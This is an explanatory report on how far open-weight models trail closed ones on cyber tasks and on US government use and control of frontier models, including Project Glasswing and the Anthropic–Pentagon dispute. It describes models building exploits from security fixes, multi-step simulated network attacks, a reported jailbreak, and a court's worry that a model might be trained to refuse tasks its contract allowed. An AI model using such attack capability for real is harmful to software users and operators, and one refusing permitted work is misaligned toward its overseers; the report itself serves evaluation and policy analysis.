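The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures cyber skills in two ways. Its narrow tasks each require a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Its cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

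In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 narrow tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier, but on cyber ranges it matched only a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The second explanation would mean that open-weight models are further behind on long tasks in general.

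Together with CAISI's results, this gives five different lags for GLM-5.2:

| What the test measured | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Cyber skills, several benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
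| General ability, several benchmarks (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was strong on general tests, where Raschka puts it 95 days behind, but much weaker at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable closed models managed to run code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but far behind the leading American models at 28.5. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general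 knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Moonshot may also have put less effort into cyber skills.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically on those skills. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws, and beat Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The lag had disappeared on that test, but on Epoch AI's broader cyber index GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier, as Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* in October 2026. The broader index is a better guide to what an attacker could do, because a developer can prepare a model for one kind of task more easily than for many.

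Open-weight models trail by more than four months on at least one skill besides hacking. In September, Epoch AI found them about seven months behind at interpreting photographs of IKEA furniture at different stages of assembly. Few developers are likely to train for that, so the result may show how far behind open-weight models are on tasks developers haven't trained them for.

AISI's newest result, from December, suggests that the cyber lag has changed little. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 148 days, or nearly five months.

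### Cost per task

Most benchmarks rank models by success rate, regardless of what they cost to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus.

Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. If each new attempt had the same 10% chance, ten more would produce at least one success about 65% of the time. On a real network, however, failed attempts might alert defenders, and AISI's simulation had none. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code in Chrome's software, and a lower price is unlikely to help with tasks where a model never succeeds. Comparing models by cost would therefore shorten the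 lag for easier tasks but leave it much the same for the hardest ones.

### Closed models in use before their release

The formula normally takes T from the day a closed company starts selling a model, although the company has been able to use it for longer. OpenAI announced o3 with its first test results on 20 December 2024, so it was running the model by then, but didn't sell access until 16 April 2025. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, o3 scores 147.3. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed that on 27 January 2026, with 148.2. Earlier open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, at 146.5, had scored slightly lower than o3.

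Open-weight developers passed o3 286 days (9.4 months) after its public release and 403 days (13.2 months) after its announcement. OpenAI may have improved o3 between the two dates, in which case the longer figure is somewhat too high. Under a looser rule for ties, an earlier open-weight model might also count as the first to catch up. Whichever open-weight model one chooses, the choice of starting date changes the lag by 117 days, almost as much as Epoch AI's four-month estimate.

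A similar calculation for cyber skills can start from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders before it released Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). Mythos 5 was only modestly better than the preview on cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If the preview was already at about the level Kimi K3.1 Pro reached in November, the lag was 211 days, or seven months instead of five.

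Even these dates are probably too late, since Anthropic must have tested the preview before announcing it. Companies also keep some models private, and the calculation can't include a model with no public scores. Open-weight developers hold models back too, but often briefly. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing the model, to test and strengthen its safety controls. For safety purposes, D should be the day the weights become public, not the day of the announcement.

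### Why the formula fails for government models

The formula works for a published research model such as Apertus, which anyone can test, but not for a classified model, which has no public score or release date. The estimates would therefore be the same whether an intelligence agency's best model were a year ahead of every company's or three years behind.

Public information supports a lower limit on the capability available to a government agency. An agency with enough chips can download the best open-weight model, so it needn't be further behind the closed companies than open-weight developers are. If it also has a company's latest model on its own network, it may not be behind at all. The agency may still be using an older model, since approving a new one for secret work may take months. Public information doesn't support an upper limit. Chips, electricity and hiring give some evidence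 of whether a government could be training a frontier model, but not of how well that model performs.

### How long defenders have

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Once a closed model can find serious software flaws, defenders with access to it can look for them and fix them before an open-weight model lets anyone search for them without safeguards or monitoring. Each defender's preparation time starts only when they get access to the closed model. If a company uses a model only internally, its lead over open-weight developers grows, but hospitals, banks and software projects get no extra time to prepare.

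The partners who received Mythos Preview in April used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. How long their advantage lasted depends on which open-weight model counts as Mythos Preview's equal. In late September, Anthropic's researchers wrote that similarly capable models had "now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Z.ai had planned to publish that model's weights in late August, so the partners had less than five months. In AISI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, so by that measure they had until November. AISI's comparison is more independent, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in stressing the dangers of a free competitor. But defenders can't safely assume the longer period, because GLM-5.3 could already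 build complete attacks.

An average lag is a poor basis for such plans. Someone who relied on Epoch AI's four-month average would have been almost two months late for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at least in general ability. But publication doesn't put a model within everyone's reach at once, because the largest models need expensive hardware. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. Attackers who can rent larger machines don't have to wait that long.

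Some attacks are also possible with a model well behind the leaders. Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for Mozilla's Firefox browser. The model built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Users could have lost files, passwords and the cookies that keep them logged in just by opening a malicious web page. However far GLM-5.3 trails the best closed model, Mozilla has only the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to protect its users from such an attack.

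## 2024 to June 2026: company models inside military and intelligence agencies

American military and intelligence agencies get their most capable AI models from the same companies that serve the public. They run copies of these models on classified networks, which have no link to the public internet. A company that supplies a copy gives up much of its usual control over a closed model. A public dispute over how much control suppliers should keep began in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models.

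### How a model gets onto a classified network

Intelligence analysts can't use a company's ordinary website for classified work, because their questions would send classified information to the company's servers. Their agency needs a copy of the model on machines it trusts. The Defense Department grades cloud services by "impact level", and level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. To qualify, a cloud company sets up separate data centres, hires staff with security clearances and passes a government review, known as accreditation.

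Anthropic took this path in November 2024. It supplied Claude, Amazon provided the cloud, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, built Claude into its own product at level 6. Analysts could then use Claude to review long documents or find patterns in data they already handled with Palantir's software. Palantir and Amazon already had accreditation, so Anthropic could reach these customers without building a classified cloud itself.

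The weights of even a very large model fit on a portable drive. Staff check the file, move it to the isolated network, install the software that runs it, and test the system before analysts may use it. Questions and answers then stay on the network, so the company can't search them for misuse, and the network's operators decide which filters to keep.

A supplier can stay involved by sending its own cleared engineers. They can diagnose faults and may notice how people use the model. But they can't discuss secret work with colleagues who lack clearance, who probably include most of the company's safety researchers.

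Agencies also want models that behave differently from the public ones. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models it had adapted for national security customers. It said the models refused less often to work with classified documents and were better at intelligence reports and important foreign languages. Such changes are reasonable, since analysts need models that will read secret documents. They also mean that published safety tests of Claude don't fully apply to Claude Gov.

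Each update has to go through the same transfer and approval, so the classified copy keeps a known flaw until someone installs the new version. Slow updates also help a military unit, because it keeps using the same model it tested.

### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The companies would train copies of their models in an accredited data centre. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases. A defence official told the magazine that the department would first test how well models performed after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

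A model can memorise parts of its training data, though it doesn't retain a secret report that it only reads to answer a question. Aalok Mehta of CSIS, a Washington think tank, warned that memorised information could leak between departments. For example, if a model trained on reports from an informant in a foreign ministry, a user cleared for satellite images but not for informants' reports could ask a harmless question about the ministry months later and receive a detail that only the informant could have known. An agency could prevent this by keeping a separate model for each group of users, but it would then have to train, test and update many models.

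After such training, the weights would presumably be secret too, so the company couldn't use them to improve its public products. The agency would also have to repeat the training whenever it moved to a newer base model. In return, it would get a specialised model near the frontier without pretraining one.

### Anthropic's two limits and the break with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Claude soon became hard to replace. Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model".

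Anthropic insisted that Claude not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy redefined the department's "Responsible AI" approach to mean using models without company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. In negotiations with Anthropic, the department demanded the use of Claude for "all lawful purposes".

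Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The designation allowed the department to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Such designations are normally used against suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military, such as companies under a hostile state's influence.

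OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but said the contract also protected limits it had set, including bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. The published wording on weapons applied only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. OpenAI relied more on technical arrangements, under which it would keep its models on cloud servers, run its own safety filters and involve employees with security clearances. A few days later, after criticism, it added more explicit wording on the surveillance of Americans.

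The main Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a review by senior officials. It doesn't require a person to approve each strike. OpenAI's promise on weapons was therefore weaker than the one Anthropic wanted. However, OpenAI had negotiated better ways to detect a breach than a supplier would have if it only handed over its weights.

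In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The companies included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, as well as Nvidia and Reflection AI, which are active in open-weight models. The department could download a published model without anyone's agreement, so it is mainly paying open-weight suppliers to help install, adapt and maintain one.

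The ban on Anthropic was incomplete. In April, Axios reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Defense Department, was using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from commercial release because of its hacking ability. The NSA's use of the model weakens the department's claim that Anthropic was too risky to rely on, but doesn't refute it, because an agency can use a model to look for software flaws without depending on it in battle.

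### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argued that a private company should have no veto over military operations. In this view, a commander can't stop during an operation to check whether a supplier's terms allow the next step. Soldiers answer to commanders, who answer to an elected president, and the law already restricts killing and surveillance. The department also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement.

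Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets on their own, though he didn't object to autonomous weapons in principle. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Government agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers, often without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI could combine them into a detailed profile of almost anyone. A ban on unlawful surveillance would not necessarily prevent this, so the two sides disagreed about real uses as well as who had the right to decide.

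Even Anthropic's wording would have been hard to apply. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". If an officer sends a drone to an area and lets it pick any tank it finds there, one lawyer might consider the weapon autonomous and another might not. Anthropic would also have struggled to detect violations, since it couldn't see what happened on the classified network.

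Another weakness of limits set by a supplier is that they bind a government only if the other leading suppliers insist on similar ones, and the Pentagon soon found companies that accepted its terms. A European developer that opposed a military use would also have to rely on its contract, because the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for defence or national security, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

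*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes separate assessments of the administration's approach by Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official responsible for policy on new military technology. Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits, and argues that the executive should not decide alone what counts as unlawful surveillance. This is the most convincing answer, because a law would apply to every supplier and every future administration. Until Congress passes one, "all lawful purposes" mostly means whatever the government's own lawyers consider lawful.

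### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one.

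Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon believed its contract allowed, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product or use it to steal data, and thought the law's history showed concern about hostile states, not about a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

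Anthropic had told the courts that it could not switch off or change Claude on the military's networks. That is plausible for a copy on an isolated network, but it only partly answers the majority's concern, because Anthropic trains each new version and training determines what a model refuses to do. The majority's reasoning could therefore apply to any developer that trains its models to refuse certain requests and disagrees with the Pentagon about those requests.

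On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said the department skipped the notice and chance to reply that Congress required. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

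By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, Michael told reporters, and he expected to finish that month. He claimed that users of Maven, a system that finds objects of military interest in images and video, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Michael had an interest in presenting the change as a success. Still, the move shows that the department could replace a leading supplier in a little over six months because several closed companies had models of similar quality, though it couldn't have replaced all of these companies.

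An agency that has a company's model may also be unable to use everything the model can do. One official told Vincent that with Claude on a home computer, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, the official couldn't build software agents or connect the model to email. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that an agency with a recent model can still be well behind the public in practice.

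### The June memorandum

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which made the Pentagon's position official policy for every national security agency. It directs agencies to use commercial or open-source models, adapt them where necessary, and buy from several suppliers. Where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, agencies may use customised models or develop their own. It also directs the Department of Energy to develop national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission, but doesn't order any agency to build a frontier model.

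#### No shut-off by the supplier

Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on. Companies also may not significantly change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. An isolated network already largely meets these requirements, because the agency has its own copy of the model. The rules matter more for a model on a company's servers, where the company could change the weights or filters for all customers at once.

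The rule has a drawback for safety, because a company that discovered a dangerous flaw would need approval before it could fix or withdraw a model in military use. The memorandum partly makes up for this by requiring models to be "controllable", which it defines as allowing people to monitor a system and take corrective action. The agency still decides whether the model is fixed or withdrawn, and it may know less than the developer about the flaw but more about the harm a sudden shutdown could cause.

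#### Ending contracts

Agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law allows. This includes subcontractors, as Anthropic was when it supplied Claude through Palantir. An agency can grant a waiver for up to a year, for purposes such as testing or sharing information about threats, but its head must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum sets no number of violations after which a company loses its contracts. The law firm Crowell (2026) expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements, which companies would have to accept or give up the business.

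#### Deadlines

The memorandum gave agencies 90 or 120 days for most of the detailed work:

| Due in 2026 | What agencies had to produce |
|---|---|
| 3 September | An updated Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons |
| 3 September | A policy for governing AI in national security systems |
| 3 September | A classified annex on sensitive matters |
| 3 September | A plan for secure computing facilities and an AI test range |
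| 3 October | Faster ways to buy the newest models from several suppliers |
| 3 October | Partnerships to protect companies' models from theft and distillation |
| 3 October | Exchanges through which agencies can share data and models |
| 3 October | Standard methods for testing AI in national security systems |

The updated weapons directive was apparently still not public in early December, three months after its deadline. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil by the end of August, in line with the order to use several suppliers, though it had wanted more suppliers before the memorandum. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether agencies met the deadline for some of the other items, because the annex is classified and two White House officials review the testing methods before any publication. The computing facilities and test range also depend on money from Congress.

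The exchanges could make the problem of memorised secrets worse, because an agency that trains a model on its own classified data and then shares the model also shares whatever it has memorised. Good tests would need to check for such leaks, as well as for the reliability and security that the memorandum emphasises.

### Dependence, and how much changed

Nguyen sees the memorandum as an attempt to manage dependence on technology that the government "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Agencies can't build better models than the companies, so they try to control the relationship by offering large contracts and help with security, threatening to end contracts, and bringing in rival suppliers. Nguyen also points out that under President Biden, companies could volunteer their frontier models for testing by a civilian standards agency, whereas the memorandum has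 national security agencies develop their own tests and write requirements into contracts.

"Cannot replicate" may be too strong, given the Department of Energy's new machines and the open-weight models that agencies can download, but neither would let an agency keep up with the companies. Nguyen is right about the agencies' position in 2026. The Pentagon reacted to losing Claude by signing up other companies, which fits his account.

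Horowitz sees more continuity than change in Trump's memorandum. The Biden memorandum it replaces also aimed to keep people accountable for the use of AI, and the Pentagon was already expected to revise its weapons directive. He is more doubtful that the administration will follow its own rules. A system that relies on commanders' accountability works only if the people in charge respect Congress and other checks, and he questions whether this White House does.

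He gives too little weight to the fact that the new memorandum leaves outsiders with fewer specific public rules by which to judge an agency. Biden's memorandum came with a framework that named forbidden uses, such as removing human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The new memorandum cancels the old one "and associated guidance". It forbids censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but otherwise relies on existing law and on rules that agencies had yet to write. Other laws and policies still restrict many dangerous uses, including those involving nuclear weapons.

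Advocacy groups were divided. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of supporting civil liberties in words only. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomes the plans to update military AI policies and hire more technical experts. Both appeared within days of the memorandum, before the detailed rules were available.

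### How Chinese agencies obtain models

China's military can download open-weight models, have its own institutes adapt them, or buy systems from contractors that adapt them. The best-documented early case used an American model, Meta's Llama. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by researchers from several Chinese institutions, including two under the army's Academy of Military Science. They had fine-tuned an early version of Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it. A few days after the Reuters report, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

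Chinese models have since become the more natural choice. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records had found a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology to drive itself on support missions.

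These records are good evidence that Chinese military units want such systems, but much weaker evidence of how well the systems perform, because a tender describes what a buyer hopes to get, and researchers and arms makers have reasons to exaggerate. Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products existed. Procurement notices also leave out the most secret work, so outsiders can probably learn more from them about logistics and training than about intelligence or nuclear forces.

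A senior American official went further in June 2025, telling Reuters that DeepSeek willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, but did not publish the evidence. The number of times procurement records mention DeepSeek can't show whether the company helped, since anyone can run its published weights without its help or knowledge. But a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse if the state asked for help. A 2017 law requires organisations to support national intelligence work, and no Chinese developer is known to have taken the military to court over limits on its models.

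China's military, like any agency with enough chips, can run at least the best open-weight models. American agencies can also download the Chinese ones, for defensive research if not for daily use, and NSPM-11 orders intelligence agencies to collect and analyse foreign AI technology.

### Who can check a model in secret use

NSPM-11 gives the main responsibility to commanders and agency heads. They know the mission, can see how their staff use a model and can order them to stop using it. But they also want the mission to succeed, and few of them can judge a model's technical weaknesses. They need specialists who can test the model and are free to report bad results.

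The Pentagon was short of specialists. By February 2026 its Responsible AI division had filled three of its 10 positions, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in a 2022 plan for responsible use were still unfinished. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) also surveyed 10 parts of the department in the summer of 2025, asking each about one AI project. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's output, and three didn't know whether they would. Four had not identified operational risks. The sample is too small to represent the 378 projects the department had counted by February 2026, but it shows that basic checks were missing for some projects. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the staff shortage.

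The office that oversees Responsible AI also promotes AI use across the department. Since August 2025 it has reported to Michael, who led the move to new suppliers. An inspector general, who investigates waste and wrongdoing within an agency, is more independent. The DoD Inspector General reviewed the same AI office in 2024 and published a redacted report. Inspectors general can work with classified information, but the defense secretary can legally block some inquiries into intelligence or military operations if Congress is informed. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

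Congress has the strongest formal powers. It can pass laws on permitted uses, withhold funding and question officials in private, and members of the intelligence committees can learn about programmes kept from their colleagues. Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress to use the annual defence bill to supervise military AI more closely. But Congress relies largely on agencies to report what they are doing. Michael said that AI could draft a required report in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). That may be a sensible way to handle some 1,400 reports a year. But Congress asks for reports partly so that officials will examine their own programmes, and an AI-written draft makes it easier to skip that work.

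Courts can order an agency to stop, but only if somebody sues. Anthropic could sue because the Pentagon punished it in public. A person whose data an agency had secretly analysed with AI would probably never find out. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it couldn't show that the government had intercepted their communications. The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets.

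Although the supplier understands the model best, it usually knows the least about how the model is used. OpenAI's filters and cleared employees may let it see some of that use, but employees who saw a problem could report it only through channels open to people with clearance. A supplier has more influence before delivery, when it decides what to train the model to refuse. If the September ruling stands, a company that uses this influence against the Pentagon's wishes risks the same designation that Anthropic received.

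## April to October 2026: the US government steps into company releases

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the government's own use of AI. In the same months, other parts of the US government began to influence when companies could offer their models to everyone else, partly in response to a decision Anthropic had made on its own.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. This let them search their own systems for flaws before anyone else had such a model. Anthropic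 offered up to $100 million of free use and set a price for later use of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. In FFmpeg, a video program built into much other software, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine. Developers had fixed all of these flaws by the time of the announcement. For many flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short code that is computed from a text but doesn't reveal it. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute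 the code and confirm that the company already had them in April.

Restricting a leading model gives defenders time, but it also limits who can check the developer's claims. UK AISI evaluated Mythos Preview's cyber skills, but most independent researchers couldn't test the model. Apart from that evaluation, the hashes and the published fixes, outsiders had to rely mainly on Anthropic and its partners for information. Anthropic also decided who got protection first. Security companies that competed with launch partners Cisco or Palo Alto Networks had to do without a tool their rivals had. Small hospitals benefited only indirectly, when a partner fixed software they used. Anthropic could use the model for its own work whether or not it gave customers access.

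On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had one within the month. An open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached the level of Mythos 5 in AISI's tests in early November.

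### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI had begun sorting its cybersecurity customers before Glasswing started. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme had grown to thousands of people and organisations. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Cyber, a version adapted for security work, to users who passed identity checks. It later offered such models to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

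Daybreak withheld less from the public than Glasswing, in which Anthropic had kept back a whole generation of model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5, which anyone could use. That difference is small, so approved customers probably gained more from GPT-5.5-Cyber's fewer refusals than from its extra skill.

Both companies later moved toward tiered access. In August, OpenAI set up two tiers and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). In October, Anthropic opened three tiers that security teams could apply to join, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. An application process is fairer than a list of chosen partners, though the company still decides who qualifies.

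### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Glasswing expanded. Officials had argued for weeks about how restrictive and how compulsory its testing programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The order appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It creates a category called "covered frontier model" but leaves the definition to a secret test of cyber skills. A review has four steps:

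1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is developing belongs in the category.
2. Agencies measure the model's cyber skills with classified benchmarks. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides whether the model is above the threshold.
3. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
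4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

A company that wants its partners to have a model on 1 October would give the government access from about 1 September, and might offer the model to the public in November. The order sets no timetable for public release, although some news reports described the 30 days as a wait before it.

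The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. Companies can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they are real and decide which to fix first. Anthropic reported in June that checking and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them, which is a good reason to coordinate this work. Without coordination, five companies might scan the same free program and each report the same flaw to the few volunteers who maintain it. But the order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress.

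Developers can decline to take part in the review, and the order doesn't require those who take part to fix what the government finds. The order's section on frontier models states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. However, that limit applies only to that section, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' powers under existing laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

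### The export-control letter

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, it wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as its first model of this class for general use. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners, but has stronger safeguards. Anthropic had been testing these safeguards for weeks with the US government, UK AISI and private firms, so its 2 June statement was probably out of date or too cautious.

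At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. Lutnick threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which summarises a Bloomberg report on the letter.

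Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The order concerned foreigners, but Americans lost access too, including those using Mythos 5 to protect important software. The shutdown also showed that a developer can withdraw a closed model from all its users.

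On 26 June Lutnick partly relented and allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to listed organisations, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put at more than 100 American companies, agencies and other institutions. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to alter the list at any time. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners at home and abroad.

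### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The June letter gave no details of the security concern. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's later explanation that Amazon had warned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had not responded seriously. According to Semafor, officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), which did little to explain what had been wrong.

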